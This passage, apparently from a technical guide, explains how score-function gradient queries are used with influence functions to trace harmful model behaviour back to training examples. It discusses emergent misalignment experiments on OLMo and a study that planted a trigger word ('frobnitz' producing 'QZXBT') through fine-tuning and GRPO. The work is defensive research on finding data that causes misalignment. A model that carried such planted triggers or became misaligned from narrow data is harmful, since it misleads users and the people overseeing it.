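The last sum is the expected value of v(a)∇log p(a) when the model samples the answer. With K sampled answers a₁ to a_K, the developer can therefore estimate

∇P ≈ (1/K) Σⱼ v(aⱼ) ∇log p(aⱼ)

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the sampling equals ∇P. It is called the score-function gradient because statisticians call ∇log p the score. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own outputs, it is usually called the policy gradient. The method uses only the judge's numerical outputs, so it doesn't require differentiating the judge.

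Averaging the estimates over n prompts gives the mean query gradient for the behavior rate. It is also the gradient of

F(θ) = (1/nK) Σ v(a) log p(a | x, θ)

where the sum runs over all nK sampled answers, and the answers and verdicts stay fixed. F is an ordinary measurement function, so one solve is enough. Its value is not the behavior rate, but its gradient at the trained parameters is an estimate of the rate's gradient.

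For 44 prompts with ten answers each, the developer needs 440 query gradients instead of 44. With one gradient for each of her 5,900 training examples and an iterative solver that takes as much compute as 1,000 gradients, this raises the total compute from the equivalent of 6,944 gradients to 7,340.

The answers must come from the same distribution used to compute the log-probabilities. A researcher who samples at a lower temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely, should also compute the log-probabilities at that temperature.

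### Subtracting a baseline

A harmless answer has v = 0 and contributes nothing to the estimate above, although it also carries information about what the model does instead. The developer can use it by subtracting a baseline b from every verdict on a prompt. The expected value of the estimate doesn't change, because the probabilities of all answers always sum to 1:

Σₐ p(a) · b ∇log p(a) = b Σₐ ∇p(a) = b ∇(1) = 0

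The only requirement is that b does not depend on the answer that it is subtracted from.

Suppose a model has one parameter, the logit of a harmful "Yes", and says "Yes" with probability P = 0.45. The gradient of log p is 0.55 for "Yes" and −0.45 for "No", and the true gradient of P is 0.2475. Without a baseline, a sampled "Yes" contributes 0.55 and a "No" contributes 0. With a baseline of b = 0.45, they contribute 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.30 and (−0.45) × (−0.45) = 0.20. Both estimates average 0.2475, but the baseline reduces the standard deviation of one answer's contribution from 0.27 to 0.05, so the developer needs about 30 times fewer answers for the same accuracy.

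The baseline helps much less with long answers, because most of the gradient of a 200-token answer is unrelated to the verdict. The baseline multiplies the variance of that part by 1 − P, which is 0.55 here and 0.99 for a behavior with a rate of 1 percent.

The best simple baseline would be P itself, which the developer doesn't know. The mean verdict v̄ of the K answers is a natural substitute, but it includes the answer that it is subtracted from. Yang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *GradAlign*, show that this does little harm. If v̄₋ⱼ is the mean of the other K − 1 verdicts, which is a valid baseline for answer j, then

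vⱼ − v̄ = ((K − 1)/K) · (vⱼ − v̄₋ⱼ)

For example, if four of ten answers are harmful, centering on the sample mean gives a harmful answer a weight of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Centering on the mean of the other nine verdicts instead gives 1 − 3/9 = 2/3, and 0.6 is 0.9 times 2/3. In general, centering on the sample mean multiplies the unbiased estimate by exactly (K − 1)/K, which doesn't change its direction.

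The shrinkage matters only if K varies between prompts. A prompt with ten judged answers has a factor of 0.9, while one with only two left has a factor of 0.5 and gets too little weight in the average. Dividing each prompt's sum by K − 1 instead of K removes the shrinkage.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm for training language models with rewards, also divides the centered rewards by their standard deviation within each prompt. Yang and colleagues prove that for verdicts of 0 and 1 this preserves the expected direction of each prompt's gradient but changes its length. For a single prompt the change is harmless. In an average over prompts, it gives the prompts different weights. Their formula leads to these weights on ∇P:

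| Behavior rate on the prompt | Centered, 10 answers | Centered and divided, 10 answers | Centered and divided, very many answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 10.1 |

With many answers, the weight on each prompt's ∇P approaches 1/√(P(1 − P)). This is between the weight of 1 for the gradient of the mean rate and the weight of 1/(P(1 − P)) for the gradient of the mean logit. Leaving out the division gives an estimate of the gradient of the behavior rate itself.

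With graded scores, dividing by the standard deviation can change the direction of the expected gradient even for a single prompt. Yang and colleagues give an example with three equally likely answers that earn rewards of 0, 1 and 3. The true gradient with respect to the three logits is proportional to (−4, −1, 5). With two samples per prompt, dividing by the standard deviation preserves only which answer scored higher, and the expected gradient becomes proportional to (−1, 0, 1).

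### Sampled answers and prewritten answers

With no baseline, the estimate is the sum of the log-probability gradients of the harmful answers, divided by the total number of answers. If the developer instead averages over only the harmful answers, pooled across all prompts, only the divisor changes. At a harmful rate of 45 percent, 198 of 440 answers are harmful, so the result is 440/198 times as large and ranks the training examples identically. The average log-probability of harmful answers that the model itself sampled is therefore a good query for the behavior rate.

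The gradient formula weights each answer a by p(a), the probability that the model gives it. Sampling supplies this weight because the model gives likely answers more often. The same average over prewritten answers does not estimate the gradient, because a prewritten answer enters the average even if the model would never give it.

Suppose the model can answer a prompt in three ways: harmful answer A with probability 0.40, harmful answer B with 0.05, and harmless answer C with 0.55. The table gives the gradients with respect to the three logits.

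| Quantity | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior rate | 0.22 | 0.03 | −0.25 |
| Mean log p of sampled harmful answers (expected value) | 0.49 | 0.06 | −0.55 |
| Log p of prewritten answer B | −0.40 | 0.95 | −0.55 |

The second row is the first divided by 0.45. A training example that raises the logit of A by 0.1 raises the behavior rate by about 0.022. The sampled query gives the example a positive score, but the prewritten query gives it a negative score because making A more likely leaves less probability for B.

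In principle, the developer could correct for this by weighting each prewritten answer by how likely the model is to produce it, relative to how likely its writer was. For long answers these weights differ by many orders of magnitude, so one answer would dominate the estimate. Answers sampled from an earlier checkpoint have a milder form of the same problem. Yang and colleagues give the high variance of such weights as a reason to sample new answers from the current model each time they compute a query.

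The result also depends on how the gradients of the harmful answers are averaged. If one prompt gave nine harmful answers out of ten and another gave one, pooling all the harmful answers gives the first prompt 90 percent of the weight, while averaging within each prompt first gives each prompt half. Within a prompt whose rate of harmful answers is P, the expected average gradient over harmful answers is ∇P/P, or ∇log P. The second method therefore estimates the gradient of the mean log rate, which corresponds to the geometric mean of the rates instead of the arithmetic mean. It also omits prompts with no harmful answers in the sample.

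For Infra, the averaged query on solved math and programming problems, Kou and colleagues paired each problem the model had answered correctly with a correct answer, but they don't specify whether that answer was the model's own or a reference solution. If they sampled one answer per problem and kept the correct ones, a problem entered the pool with a probability equal to the model's accuracy on it. The average is then a score-function estimate of the gradient of accuracy, up to a constant factor, with K = 1 and no baseline. If they used reference solutions, the query measures how likely the model is to reproduce those solutions, and a training example that teaches a different correct method could score badly.

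*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) provides some direct evidence on how to build queries. Nautiyal trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to answer prompts containing the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another nonsense word, "QZXBT". A short round of ordinary fine-tuning taught the model this association, and GRPO training then gave extra reward to some of the answers that contained "QZXBT". Nautiyal compared the gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens in the model's answers with two queries, one from places where the word occurred in the model's own responses and the other from a constructed answer that began with it.

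| Training run | Cosine with query from the model's responses | Cosine with constructed query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.230 | −0.027 |
| 2 | 0.114 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.295 | −0.111 |

The constructed query was useless in two runs and pointed the wrong way in the third. Nautiyal attributes the difference to context, since the model used the word mid-sentence and the constructed answer put it first. The comparison supports building queries from real responses, but it covers only one planted word and doesn't use retraining to test a ranking of the training data.

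### Removing data that raises misalignment

Paulo and colleagues ran the fullest test of a score-function query, and the developer's case follows their experiment. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data becomes harmful in unrelated conversations. They trained a LoRA adapter on OLMo 3 7B for one pass over the 5,900 examples. Most of the 44 evaluation prompts are about subjects other than careers, such as a pan of burning oil, an ex-partner who has cut off contact, and what the model would do as ruler of the world.

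Their judge, Qwen 3 32B, scored the alignment of the ten answers to each prompt from 0 to 9. They subtracted each prompt's mean score and weighted the log-probability gradients by the centered scores, so aligned and misaligned answers contribute with opposite signs. In their view, this keeps the query from picking up features that all the answers share, such as being written in English.

Because the weights are graded scores, the query targets the mean alignment score rather than the rate of answers scoring below 3. An answer that drops from 8 to 5 changes the mean as much as one that drops from 5 to 2, but only the second changes the rate. Paulo and colleagues found that the average score and the threshold gave qualitatively the same results in their evaluations. A developer who wants to target the rate can replace each score with 1 if it is below 3 and with 0 otherwise.

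Paulo and colleagues ranked the training examples with EK-FAC and, separately, by the cosine similarity between the query and each training gradient at the last checkpoint, after a random projection. The cosine method omits the influence formula's inverse Hessian and divides by the length of the training gradient, so its scores don't estimate how much the misalignment rate would change. Paulo and colleagues used it for their comparisons across models because it is much faster.

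To check the rankings, they removed 20 percent of the training examples and retrained 12 times per condition, with four random initializations and three data orders. As a baseline, they ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and answers and does not use the trained model. The table gives approximate misalignment rates with EK-FAC as the influence method. Training on the full dataset gave a rate of about 45 percent.

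| Ranking | Top 20 percent removed | Bottom 20 percent removed |
|---|---|---|
| Influence scores | 40 | almost 55 |
| WildGuard harmfulness | no significant change | 47 |

Removing a random 20 percent barely changed the rate. If a single evaluation with 440 answers has a sampling error of about 2.4 points, the average over 12 runs has an error of about 0.7 points, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a five-point drop. Differences between training runs add to the error. EK-FAC did slightly better than cosine similarity across this dataset and two others, which contain bad advice about cars and education.

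The misalignment rate can rise after removing the bottom 20 percent, even though every example in the dataset is bad advice, because a harmful example can still pull the model toward milder answers than it would otherwise give. One of the ten lowest-ranked examples recommends a beginners' Scrum course to an engineer with 14 years of experience, while one of the ten highest-ranked tells a returning customer service worker to explain a career gap as undercover intelligence work. The highest-scoring examples tended to be more overconfident and more plainly wrong, but selecting data by these properties changed the misalignment rate less than selecting by influence score did.

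The ranking was also informative between its extremes. Paulo and colleagues sorted the examples into ten equal groups by influence and trained on one group at a time. The misalignment rate was about 20 points higher after training on the most influential group than on a random tenth of the data, and about 20 points lower after training on the least influential group. The rate generally rose with influence across the groups, though not at every step. The loss and length of the training examples predicted little, and repeating data to keep the number of training steps constant made almost no difference.

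Another experiment mixed bad advice with an equal amount of good advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC (the chance that a random bad example ranks above a random good one) of 0.9998, while EK-FAC reached only 0.9171. Yet removing the top 20 percent of examples ranked by EK-FAC left a slightly lower misalignment rate than removing the top 20 percent ranked by WildGuard. An example's harmfulness is related to its effect on the model's behavior but is not the same thing, and the developer wants to know the effect.

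Paulo and colleagues use the same 44 prompts to build the query and to measure the result in their filtering experiments, so the ranking could in theory be fitted to those prompts. They repeated the ten-group experiment with rankings from only 22 or 36 prompts and found nearly the same relationship between influence and misalignment. That test is limited because they still evaluated on all 44 prompts, including those in the query. Splitting the prompts by topic gave better evidence, because rankings built from one of three categories, such as questions about safety, also predicted misalignment on the other two, only slightly less well than on their own category.

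A ranking from one model does not transfer fully to another. Scores from other models were generally less effective than OLMo's own for filtering OLMo's training data, and some pairs of models had negatively correlated scores on the career dataset. The developer should therefore compute scores on the model whose harmful answers she wants to explain.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the score-function query, because Paulo and colleagues did not try a query built from prewritten harmful answers. The experiment also shows that filtering has limits when every example in the dataset is bad. Removing the worst fifth left the rate at 40 percent, and even a model trained on only the least influential examples was misaligned.

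### The same gradient in data selection

To choose new training data, the developer can use the score-function gradient in the first-order formula of Xia and colleagues instead of the gradient of the loss on reference answers.

In *NICE*, Wang and colleagues use this approach to select instruction-tuning data. NICE did better in a range of settings than existing selection methods that aim to lower the next-token loss on validation answers, and models trained on its selected subsets often beat models trained on the full data. It also works without reference answers if the metric doesn't need them, for instance when a reward model scores the answers. This fits the developer's case, since she has a judge but no list of correct advice. The comparison changes both where the answers come from and how they are weighted, so it supports the method as a whole rather than either change alone.

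In *ROSE*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also criticize next-token loss, but they build their query from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, with a loss that falls as the model favors the preferred answer. They report that training on 5 percent of the data gives results competitive with training on all of it. Their query is closely related to the score-function gradient. If the developer samples two answers and exactly one is harmful, centering gives them weights of 0.5 and −0.5, and the estimate is a quarter of the difference between their log-probability gradients. The gradient of a preference loss on the same pair is also a multiple of this difference, but the multiple depends on how strongly the model already favors one answer. If the pairs are prewritten instead of sampled from the model, the query is no longer tied to the behavior rate.

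Yang and colleagues use an averaged query to choose problems for reinforcement learning. They compute a policy gradient for each problem in a small validation set, average these gradients, and rank candidate training problems by the cosine similarity of their policy gradients to the average. Every ten training steps, they sample new answers and rank again. In one test, the target task was Countdown, a number puzzle that made up only 12 percent of the training pool. After 50 steps, the model trained on their selection solved 34.0 percent of held-out puzzles, compared with 10.4 percent after random selection. With 10 validation problems instead of 100, it still solved 32.7 percent. Countdown differs a lot from the rest of that pool, so these problems are easier to rank than 5,900 examples of career advice.

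Quirke and colleagues built the calculation into Bergson. The user samples several answers per prompt, has a language model assign each a reward for how strongly it shows the behavior, and adds the rewards to the dataset as a column. The library computes a loss based on Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, and drops answers that have no reward. If the judge fails often on some prompts, the user should check how many answers remain on each, because the (K − 1)/K factor depends on that number.

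### Rare behaviors

At a rate of 1 percent, ten sampled answers are all harmless with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 90 percent. About 40 of the developer's 44 prompts would therefore give ten identical verdicts, which centering turns into zeros. The whole query would depend on about four harmful answers. It would still be unbiased, but another 440 samples would produce about four different harmful answers and probably a different ranking. Prompts that almost always produce the behavior have the same problem, since centering also turns ten harmful verdicts into zeros.

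To see at least one harmful answer on 90 percent of the prompts, she would need 230 answers per prompt, or about 10,000 in total. Sampling and judging them takes much of the compute, but she can skip computing most of the gradients. If she drops a random nine tenths of the harmless answers and multiplies the weights of the rest by ten, the estimate stays unbiased. This adds little noise because, at a rate of 1 percent, a harmless answer has a centered weight of only −0.01.

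Graded scores also help. If no answer scores below 3 but some score 5 and others 9, the centered scores are not all zero, so the query still has a direction. However, that direction estimates the gradient of the mean score, and the training examples that lower a score from 9 to 5 may not be the ones that produce a rare score of 1.

### Errors by the judge

The score-function gradient is the gradient of the rate at which the judge labels answers harmful, rightly or wrongly. Errors unrelated to an answer's content do little damage on average. Suppose the judge randomly misses 20 percent of harmful answers and flags 5 percent of harmless ones. If v is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, the expected verdict is 0.05 + 0.75v. The expected gradient is then 0.75∇P, where P is the true rate of harmful answers, so the ranking of training examples does not change.

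The random errors do add noise, especially when the behavior is rare. At a true rate of 1 percent, the same judge flags 5.75 percent of the answers, and 86 percent of the flagged answers are harmless. An experiment by Yang and colleagues illustrates how random verdicts average out. They replaced the rewards of half of their training problems with coin flips. Only 17.8 percent of the problems their method initially selected were corrupted, because the gradients of the corrupted problems had no consistent direction to match the query.

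Systematic errors are worse, because taking more samples doesn't remove them. If the judge tends to mark blunt answers as harmful, the query will find training examples that teach bluntness. Paulo and colleagues compared their judge's scores with GPT-4.1-mini's and found a correlation of about 0.9. They also removed a sentence from the judge's instructions that expressed worry about the model being harmful, and the scores hardly changed. Two language models may share a bias, though, so the developer should also read a sample of the flagged answers.

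### Long answers

The gradient of an answer's log-probability is the sum of the gradients of its tokens' log-probabilities. Given the earlier tokens, each token's gradient averages to zero when the token is sampled from the model. The gradients of different tokens are therefore uncorrelated and their variances add up, so the gradient of a 400-token answer has about ten times the variance of a 40-token answer's gradient. If the verdict depends on the same few token choices in both, the developer needs about ten times as many long answers for an equally precise query.

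Dividing each answer's gradient by its length reduces the noise but changes the target, because short answers then count more than their share of the behavior rate. A researcher can more safely limit the length of the answers when sampling them, provided that she measures the behavior rate at the same length. She can also drop the gradients of tokens that come after the verdict is settled, because their expected contribution is zero. This applies, for example, if the first 50 tokens tell a user to pour water on burning oil and nothing later could change the judge's verdict.

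In a related result, Nautiyal found that the gradient of the planted word's own tokens matched the query from real responses in all three runs, but the gradient of the whole response did not reliably separate answers with the word from those without it. The word made up a small part of each response, and the other tokens dominated the gradient.

### Variation between samples and training runs

Yang and colleagues measured how much sampling noise affects the ranking. They computed the cosine similarities between training problems and the validation gradient twice, with different random seeds, and correlated the two sets.

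| Answers per problem | Correlation between two samplings |
|---|---|
| 32 | 0.30 |
| 128 | 0.49 |
| 512 | 0.79 |

If the noise in the two samplings is independent, the correlations with noise-free similarities are the square roots of these numbers, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.89. Even 128 answers per problem give a rough ranking. The developer should see less noise, because the training gradients behind these numbers also come from sampled answers, while the developer's come from fixed texts. With only ten answers per prompt, the scores of Paulo and colleagues correlated at 0.75 to 0.85 between different seeds of the same model.

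Nautiyal's results are a stronger warning. The task was to identify the sampled answers that contained the planted word by comparing their gradients with a query for it. The model also gave these answers a higher average log-probability, and this measure of fluency alone identified them at least as well as any gradient method. After correcting for fluency, Nautiyal used AUC, where 0.5 is chance level, to compare ranking answers by their gradient's cosine with the query and by the gradient's length, which does not depend on the query.

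| Training run | AUC, cosine with the query | AUC, gradient length alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| 2 | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| 3 | 0.629 | 0.737 |

The three runs differed only in their random seeds, yet each supports a different conclusion about which ranking works. Sampling new answers from the second run's model lowered its cosine result from 0.624 to 0.526, which is indistinguishable from chance. The confidence interval for the original result, 0.548 to 0.700, did not account for this change because it covered only the variation within one set of answers. The strength of the behavior also varied, with the trained models producing the word on 100, 40 and 70 percent of the test prompts.

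The planted-word experiment is a hard test. It used one small model in which the behavior had nearly saturated, and it ranked newly sampled answers from the model instead of the original training answers. Nautiyal's results show that a developer should check a ranking from one set of sampled answers before trusting it. They don't cast doubt on the rankings from Paulo and colleagues, who confirmed them by retraining 12 times per condition.

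With ten answers per prompt, a researcher can check sampling noise by splitting each prompt's answers into two groups of five, centering each group separately, and measuring the correlation between the training-example rankings from the two mean queries. This takes two solves and no new gradients. A low correlation means she needs more answers, each of which takes one more query gradient. To test whether the influence ranking mostly reflects gradient length, she can rank the training examples by gradient length alone, remove the top 20 percent, and retrain. If the behavior rate falls as much as it does when she removes the top 20 percent by influence, the query has added nothing.
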